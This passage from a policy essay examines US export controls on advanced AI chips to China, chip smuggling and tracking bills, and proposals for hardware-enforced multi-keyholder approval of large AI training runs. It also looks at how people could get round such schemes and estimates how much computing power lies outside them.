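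BIS had expected some designs of this kind. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of less powerful chips whose makers had to notify BIS in advance. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would restrict exports of any chip redesigned to avoid the new limits. The H20 still stayed on sale for more than a year.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

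In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. The published thresholds did not change. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. By July the administration had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

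In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. Within the previous eight months, the administration had restricted the H20, a chip below the performance threshold. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance and more than three times the threshold.

In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what its maker shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters had to show that American buyers would not face shortages, and recipients had to screen remote users. The cap rises with American sales, so it does not set a fixed limit on how much computing power China can buy.

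Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by November 2026. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

The government had the power to permit the H200 sales, so neither Nvidia nor its customers evaded the rules. But the sales show that a technical threshold does little to bind the office that administers it. Supporters argued that Chinese developers would otherwise switch to Huawei's chips, and that the United States gains if they stay dependent on Nvidia. That may be right, but it is an argument about whether to restrict sales at all, and it would apply however well the threshold was drawn.

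### Were the thresholds badly drawn?

Companies complained about the limits from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answers 43 sets of comments on the first rule. One commenter thought only a small group of experts could understand the rule, and that cautious firms would refuse lawful orders. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, would take the lost sales. Others wanted the bureau to consult the industry before acting and to allow more time to prepare.

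BIS denied that the rule was so hard to understand but simplified the calculations. It replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

The companies were right that BIS had drawn the first threshold badly, though the A800 suggests a different fault from the one they complained about. The rule covered only chips that reached both its processing-power and link-speed figures, so slowing a chip's links exempted it, however powerful it was. The H20 exposed a similar weakness in the 2023 rule, which left out memory speed. Both times, Nvidia kept much of the useful performance that BIS hadn't measured.

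A published limit gives chip designers a target, while a vaguer rule is harder to design around but leaves companies unsure what they may sell. Nvidia built its H20 stock under the published rules, and the letter of April 2025 made much of it unsaleable. Against this, one can argue that a company knows the risk when it designs a chip with a performance score of 2,368 to stay under a limit of 2,400, especially after a minister has announced how she will respond. Both arguments have merit, and laws based on the compute used to train a model face the same choice. Revising the limit often, with some notice, seems the least bad answer, but it requires an office that wants the limit to be effective.

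### Foreign subsidiaries

The 2022 rule mostly depended on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could try to buy through a subsidiary in another country. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operated. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers abroad to continue training their models.

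The government later unintentionally cast doubt on this clear rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. BIS had promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but a year later no replacement had appeared (Holland & Knight, 2026). Exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement for subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

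A related measure lasted only weeks. BIS keeps a list of companies it considers a threat to American security, and until September 2025 the restrictions on them did not cover a subsidiary unless BIS had listed it by name. Mondaq's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule* describes how BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. In November, after a trade truce with Beijing, the government chose to reopen the gap by suspending the change for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

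### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time in a data centre abroad, so the chips never enter China. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The local operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

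BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if they know it provides companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100 chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) shows that the abandoned Biden rule would have let a buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

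Two features make the new limit harder to avoid. BIS counts data centres that pool their computing as a single data centre. The limit also applies after the original sale, so an operator who later starts serving Chinese companies above it needs permission for chips already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

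The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that ranks products for shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. An exemption that depends on a label encourages relabelling, as the American dispute over "policy" jobs shows. This exemption is fairly narrow, because the system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking and must not generate content, but a regulator would still need to know what the chips are used for to check that those conditions are met.

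BIS's power to make the rule is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote use, which implies that BIS thought it lacked that authority. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate did not, and BIS made the rule without it.

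BIS also reinterpreted an existing rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says exporters have always needed a licence for chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, or for a data centre whose main remote user is such a company. It advised firms that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier advice about computing services have some reason to feel misled.

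### Diversion through third countries

Smuggling differs from designing chips to stay within the limits, or renting them, because the seller or a later owner sends a controlled chip to China without the required licence. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that a congressional committee had concluded that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips. But finding a restricted chip in China does not prove that it was smuggled. An H800 sold there in the summer of 2023 was sold lawfully, because the chip was not restricted until that autumn.

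Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. This is the most careful public estimate, and it appears in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which they wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The range is very wide because they worked largely from public reports of smuggling and had to judge how much of it never becomes public.

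Other figures allow only rough checks. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Assuming a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the $800 million from eight such networks would buy 20,000 chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, and each billion would buy 25,000 chips at the same price. These are allegations, and they cover several years.

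NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan finding that the share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 per cent after the controls began. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because multinational companies often receive invoices in Singapore for equipment they install elsewhere. The public evidence as a whole supports an estimate of tens of thousands of smuggled chips, though hundreds of thousands are possible.

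The government has responded mainly by requiring licences for more destinations. In 2023 it extended the requirement to more than 40 countries, though it expected to approve most applications outside the embargoed group. The rule of November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients if the supplier files monthly reports. Licences let BIS examine a buyer before the sale, but they do little to control what happens to the chips afterwards.

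Investigations are also slow. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

### Tracking chips, and the bills in Congress

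The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check whether a chip has been diverted. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, which could be a signal that confirms a chip's location or could be periodic inspections. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and let the department waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

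Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and it matters more because inspections alone could satisfy the bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but not in writing, that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026, under heavy scrutiny from Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own chip-location software.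 This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though the software has not yet been tested against a determined smuggler. Tracking also does little about rental, because a chip's location does not show who is using it remotely.

The AI Overwatch Act is the only one of these measures that would have made it harder for a president alone to make a decision like the one on the H200. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, American law lets the Commerce Department permit or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress. The bill would give Congress a larger part in reviewing changes to the rules. It would also bar sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least eighteen months.

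By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach both bills, and a third on chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act was not included, although the AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on remote access. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but both chambers still had to vote on this one.

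## Keyholder approval of AI computing, and who decides what needs approval

American export rules govern who may buy an advanced chip. Keyholder approval would apply later, when the owner wants to start a very large job. Researchers have described such schemes in some detail.

### How three of five keyholders would approve a training run

Under m-of-n approval, at least m of n keyholders must agree. Suppose a law requires approval from three of five keyholders for any training run above 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a run). A company wants to do a run twice that size on 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take nearly four months at 40 per cent of the chips' top speed.

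1. The company declares the job: its purpose, the chips, the amount of computing and the planned safety tests. Software turns the declaration into a short digital fingerprint, so that nobody can swap in a different declaration unnoticed.
2. The company sends the request to all five keyholders.
3. Each keyholder reviews it and, if satisfied, signs the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that only that keyholder has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
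4. Three signatures make a licence, which the company loads onto the chips. The licence lists the chips it covers, a computing budget and an expiry date.
5. A security processor beside each chip compares the signatures with the five public keys in its memory. With fewer than three valid signatures, the chip will not run the job.
6. When the budget or the time runs out, the chips stop until the company obtains a new licence.

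These steps combine several proposals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that start a job only when every party has signed it, and calls the idea speculative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers licences that need signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments. It also explains that a licence has to expire because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but can't renew the licence alone.

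When m of n keyholders must approve a job, someone has to control m of them to get a bad job approved, or n − m + 1 to block a good one. If three of five must sign, both numbers are three. Requiring four signatures makes it harder to get a bad job approved, but it also lets any two keyholders block a good one. If all five must sign, one keyholder who is ill, bribed or offline can block any job.

Keyholders also need to know enough about a job to judge it, and some of the details are trade secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a claim about a job without revealing the data behind it. In practice, developers may set the terms of access themselves. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026.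 One of them, Apollo Research, will see unreleased models and training data. But OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, and Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A keyholder working under such terms could still refuse to approve a job, which would give it more leverage than an assessor has.

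### What exists and what is still a proposal

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates approval by several keyholders "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would choose the keyholders, how they would store their keys, or what would happen if one failed to answer.

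Some of the necessary technology already exists. The H100 counts its own operations, checks that its firmware (built-in software) carries a valid signature, and can prove its identity to another computer. Intel sells processors with features that customers can unlock later with a licence. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose licences that give each chip a limited computing budget. They think developers could get such licences working on existing chips within a year through a firmware update, but that a well-funded owner might tamper with the firmware or forge a licence.

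A version that can withstand tampering by its owner needs new hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, "guarantee" processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone opens the case, the device wipes its secret keys. The guarantee processor also labels each intermediate result with the amount of computing that went into it, so that a later check can add up the total for a finished model. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure.

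Ansari places this design on the third step, "requires R&D". He cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. He also notes that the existing security features on Nvidia's chips covered only work done on a single chip, while the largest training runs use thousands at once. Nvidia has indicated that it will extend these features.

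### Four powers over scope

The five keyholders receive only the requests that the rules send them. At least four other decisions determine which requests those are, and someone other than the keyholders might make each of them.

- Defining a covered job. Someone chooses the threshold and decides what counts towards it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would leave it to an international body to say which chips matter, and expect the parties to renegotiate thresholds over time.
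- Granting exemptions. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign certain workloads as safe, so that chips would run them without a licence. They warn that if single states can grant themselves such permissions, international rules could lose their force.
- Changing the firmware. Consumer devices typically accept any update that carries the manufacturer's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that several parties should have to approve updates, but points out that an update can also change how the device accepts later ones. One bad update could therefore lower the requirement from three signatures to one.
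- Declaring an emergency. A scheme needs some way to act when keyholders cannot respond in time. Whoever may declare the emergency can then run a job without them, for as long as the rule allows.

The power to update the firmware is the most dangerous because whoever holds it can alter the other three without changing any law. If an update raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, all five keyholders would still have their keys but would receive no requests. Designers could make part of the logic impossible to update, but then nobody could fix a mistake in it.

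### How existing laws draw the line

No current law requires independent approval of a training run, but several already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Article 51 lets the European Commission place a smaller model in this class, and Article 52 lets a developer argue that its large model does not belong there. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member governments can block. Al Ramiah and colleagues welcome this arrangement because thresholds go out of date quickly. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26.

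The AI Act's exclusions matter as much as its numerical threshold. Article 2 exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by a private company. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Because the military exemption requires exclusive use, the Act still covers a system that also serves civilian customers. But somebody has to judge whether a use is exclusive, and the people who know most about a secret military project usually work for the government or its contractor.

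California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Only the legislature can change the definition, though a state department advises it each year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be above the European threshold but below both American ones.

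In practice, developers are the first to decide whether a rule covers their model. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own figures for compute and have no independent technical way to check them. Company policies can leave even more to judgement. In a report on a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, CyberScoop said the company's policy covered deployments with "a plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards did not address. Under that wording, someone at OpenAI has to estimate a model's abilities before deciding whether to examine it fully.

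A company's duties can also depend on what it has promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. This accusation is not a regulator's finding.

The American federal government has been less open about which models its vetting covers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give officials up to thirty days' early access to any "covered frontier model". According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026), the details were to follow through a classified benchmarking process and agency rules. A developer cannot fully check from the order alone whether a model is covered, and neither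 can an outsider who suspects officials have left one out.

### What the keyholders would see

Suppose the five keyholders in the example are a judge, a safety regulator, a data-centre inspectorate, an agency of an allied government and a university laboratory. Each has different information, and none can be bribed or dismissed. Someone else could still bypass them by narrowing the range of computing that needs their approval.

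In one case, the law exempts national security work and the defence minister decides what qualifies. The company has a small defence contract, and the minister certifies the entire four-month training run under it. The chips then accept the ministry's signature instead of the three usually required. If the company later sells the model to the public, a rule worded like the European exclusion would bring the model back under the law, but only after training had finished.

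In the other case, the company does not involve the ministry. It declares the job as running a finished model for customers, which needs no approval. This is somewhat plausible because much of the computing in reinforcement learning, a common training method, goes into producing answers, which is also what a finished model does for customers. During training, the model produces huge numbers of answers and the developer adjusts it towards the best ones.

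| Keyholder | What it normally sees | National security exemption | Job relabelled as customer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Requests for approval | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safety regulator | Declarations and test results | At most, a notice that an exemption exists | A declaration of ordinary business |
| Data-centre inspectorate | Electricity, network traffic and bills | Busy chips, with no right to ask why | Busy chips, perhaps with an unusual pattern of use |
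| Allied government's agency | The chips' records of licences and use | A licence it did not sign, if the chips report it | A lot of computing under a permitted label |
| University laboratory | Finished models sent for testing | Nothing, unless the ministry sends the model | A model better than the declared training explains |

The inspectorate has the best chance of catching a false label. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the users were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software works when a developer disguises a job, and the difference between training a model and using one may shrink as methods change.

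A developer can also get around a compute threshold legally. It might train a "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train another model below the threshold. A rule that covers only released models would miss the teacher. The developer could also split a training run into pieces. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Petrie and colleagues want chips to attach records to each result, which would expose such splitting if the pieces fed into one model. They admit that their design is weaker against a system built from several separately trained networks, because each chip might process only one of them. The design also cannot distinguish a search for software flaws meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them.

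The exemption is harder to catch than the false label because the minister's certificate is valid, so an inspector who discovers the computing job finds nothing unlawful.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The nearest real precedent is a private body, the joint Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review AI models before release. It made decisions about releases but not training, and chips could run without its consent, but it faced the same question of who decides what needs approval. Accounts of its work come mostly from journalists' sources and a lawsuit, and parts of them are disputed.

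Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his own board of directors about the test.

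According to the same summary, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, was about whether it had to go through the board. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she said Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Piedmont Exedra reports a stronger claim by Musk's lawyer, that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's testimony, as Peters reports it, supports the claim about what Altman said but does not show that the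 model skipped review. Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness to assume that his version was true, and the expert did not testify that it was.

OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations in the press, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. By published accounts, OpenAI had advised against the test that Microsoft ran in India.

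If the accounts are right, cryptographic approval would have helped in two of the three episodes. Microsoft could not have run GPT-4 in India without the board's signatures if the chips had required them. Toner could have checked the claim about three approvals by asking for the three sets of signatures. But signatures would not have settled the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, because an official who believes a model is exempt doesn't request approval. The person who wanted the release told Murati what had been decided about whether the model needed approval, so she had to rely on him or ask the lawyers herself.

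### The cheapest way round

A simple model shows why more keyholders may not make a scheme safer. It is only an illustration, and no one has measured the costs. Someone who wants to run a forbidden job can capture enough keyholders, obtain an exemption, relabel the job, or use computing outside the scheme. If he picks whichever is cheapest, then:

cost of bypass = the lowest of (capture, exemption, relabelling, outside computing)

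Suppose that capturing one keyholder costs 20 units of money and political trouble, so that three cost 60. The other figures are equally invented.

| Scheme | Capture | Exemption | Relabelling | Outside computing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five must approve | 60 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Five of nine must approve | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Five of nine, and approval depends on a job's size, not its purpose | 100 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
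| The same, and five of nine must also approve exemptions | 100 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 50 |

Requiring five signatures instead of three makes capture much more expensive, but the cheapest route still costs 20. Closing the loopholes raises that to 50. In the last row, the number of keyholders still makes no difference, because with three of five, capture and exemption would each cost 60 and outside computing would remain cheapest at 50. Adding keyholders without requiring more signatures can make matters worse, since a bypasser who needs three can choose the weakest three from a longer list.

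The difficulty of each kind of bypass also depends on who attempts it. A defence minister may get an exemption with almost no effort, while a company might have to lobby for years and would find it easier to use a false label. Nvidia's slower chips for China and the government's later approval of the H200 fit this pattern, because each party used the route it controlled.

The model leaves out the possibility that honest keyholders who discover a bypass will publicise it, which may deter someone they have no power to stop. It also treats the routes as separate, although a government that captures the official in charge of exemptions gains control of the scheme without approaching any keyholder.

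### Remedies, and the danger of keyholders who set their own scope

A law could cover every job above a certain size by default, whatever its purpose, and list the exceptions. A company would then gain nothing by labelling a training run as customer use. But serving a popular model to millions of people also takes a great deal of computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting small groups of chips run freely and having authorities approve widely used models once, with their safeguards, so that most chips serving customers would need no licence. They warn that irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may be discovered years later. With coverage by default, people would argue about which exceptions to allow, which is an improvement if the list is short and public.

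Keyholders could also be required to approve changes to what needs their approval. An exemption, a higher threshold or a firmware update would then need three of five signatures, as a training run does. This is probably the most useful remedy, because it makes an exemption as hard to obtain as an approval. It does not help if the keyholders are already captured, and they might sign updates in secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that anyone can prove an update was signed by showing the signature, but proving that nobody signed a hidden update would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

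An expiry date does little if the person who granted an exemption can also renew it. President Bush renewed his own surveillance authorisations for years. A different person therefore has to decide on renewals. Exemptions and emergency runs should also be limited by the number of operations rather than by time. A 90-day exemption would cover more than three-quarters of the run in the example, whereas one limited to 10^25 FLOP would cover a twentieth of it.

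A public notice can state how much computing an exemption covers without stating what it is for, which addresses the objection governments will raise that notice would expose secret work. Petrie and colleagues describe accounting in which a data centre shows that its recorded jobs add up to the total capacity of its chips. The 50,000 chips in the example could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in a month. If approved and declared jobs account for 1 × 10^25, the remaining 4 × 10^25 is exempt, idle or unexplained, and the keyholders can ask which. A government worried about revealing even the quantity could report it to the keyholders monthly and to the public a year later. Notice must also be backed by some power, which the presiding judges of the American surveillance court lacked.

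All this gives keyholders more control over their own jurisdiction. A serious objection is that nobody elected them, and a body that decides what needs its approval can steadily extend its authority, from the largest training runs to smaller ones and then to particular customers. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules for the chips can easily exert great power over how people use them.

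An approval power can grow quickly, as one did in the summer of 2026, although the government itself held it. Three weeks after Trump signed his order for voluntary early access, OpenAI had to limit its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about twenty partners while officials approved each customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also warned the company not to proceed without agreement from more agencies. Congress had not voted on any of this. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

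The best approach seems to be for the legislature to set the outer limit of what needs approval. Keyholders could not go beyond that limit, and courts could hear a developer's complaint that they had tried. Within the limit, the executive could not exempt or relabel anything without the signatures of three keyholders, so a minister could not reduce their jurisdiction alone.

An elected legislature may itself want to narrow the scope of what needs approval. A permanent keyholder veto over a statute would be hard to defend, but giving keyholders no say would repeat the McCardle repeal. A reasonable compromise is for the statute to take effect after the next election and for any run already submitted for approval to still need it, so that a government could not use the statute to rescue one particular project.

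Keyholders who lost jurisdiction by statute would still have their keys, a complication that Chief Justice Chase did not face. If the chips accepted only updates with three of the keyholders' signatures, the old limits would keep working until three of them signed the new ones. The law would therefore have to require them to sign once the delay had passed and a court had confirmed that the statute was valid. A keyholder who still refused would be defying the legislature, and the scheme would need a lawful way to replace that key.

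## AI computing power outside the keyholders' reach

Keyholders can refuse a job only on chips that check for their signatures. Any other chip will run whatever its owner wants, no matter how carefully the law defines which jobs need approval. At least five kinds of compute could fall outside a scheme: chips made before it began, classified government clusters, data centres in countries that have not joined, undeclared sites, and clusters below the size limit. A legislature could close some of these gaps by changing the law, but closing others would require new technology or another government's consent.

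### How much compute might be outside

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a data project by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts a chip to this unit by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million chips, a figure from Epoch's data that appears to be in H100-equivalents.

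Almost all of those chips would be outside a scheme on its first day, because nobody built them to check for several keyholders' signatures. This technical gap would shrink as a share of total computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, today's chips would make up 40 per cent of it after one year and 16 per cent after two. About 20 million of them would still exist, minus any that their owners had retired.

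*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that the sealed guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Those chips would have to be found before the processor could be fitted to them.

Classified government clusters can be outside the keyholders' reach because a law exempts national security work, as the European Union's AI Act does, or because a government refuses to admit inspectors. No public estimate of these clusters' size appears to exist. Ownership data cannot provide one, because governments can rent classified capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch counts those chips as the companies' own. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

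Data centres in non-member countries are a political gap in the keyholders' reach, and the size of the gap depends on which countries join. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 13.8 gigawatts (GW) of AI data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, of which the United States had 9.2 GW. A scheme confined to American territory would have left out 4.6 GW, enough to power more than four million H100s. If companies build everything they have announced, the American share will rise from 67 to 73 per cent by 2030, but capacity elsewhere will still almost triple, to 13.2 GW. These figures depend on public disclosure, so they may understate capacity in countries that publish little.

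A law that applied to companies wherever they operated could reach more AI computing power than one that applied to sites. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But a lock that Nvidia built into its chips would not affect Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance.

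The scheme would already make undeclared sites illegal, so the difficulty is finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling alone could explain that many, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

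The count is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from its total after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error was as large as the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

Clusters below the size limit are outside the keyholders' reach because the law exempts them, and a legislature could include them by lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100. Lowering the limit from 10,000 chips to 100 could therefore give inspectors about 8 to 90 times as many buildings to consider, most of which would contain no AI chips.

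### What 10,000 chips can do in 100 days

Suppose someone has 10,000 chips outside a scheme, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed.

1. Together they perform 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.
2. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

The table shows how long the same cluster would need to reach various legal and proposed limits or to match known models. The proposed bans are the lowest and highest that Koopmanschap and Barten found in proposals for international agreements.

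| Limit or model | FLOP | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest proposed ban on training | 10^24 | 3 days |
| EU AI Act, presumption of high impact | 10^25 | 29 days |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), by Meta's own figure | 3.8 × 10^25 | 110 days |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 289 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), by outside estimates | about 5 × 10^26 | about 4 years |
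| Highest proposed ban on training | 10^27 | about 8 years |

An owner with 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the European threshold within a month, and in 100 days could nearly match the compute used to train the largest open model of 2024. The owner could not match the largest training runs of 2025 in any reasonable time. Leading developers now rarely publish how much compute they use, and newer models may have used more than Grok 4.

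Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips may be unaccounted for, and they offer that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. With a million chips, the same owner could reach 10^26 in three days, but it is very unlikely that one owner has all the missing chips, let alone in one place.

### Why controlling training may not be enough

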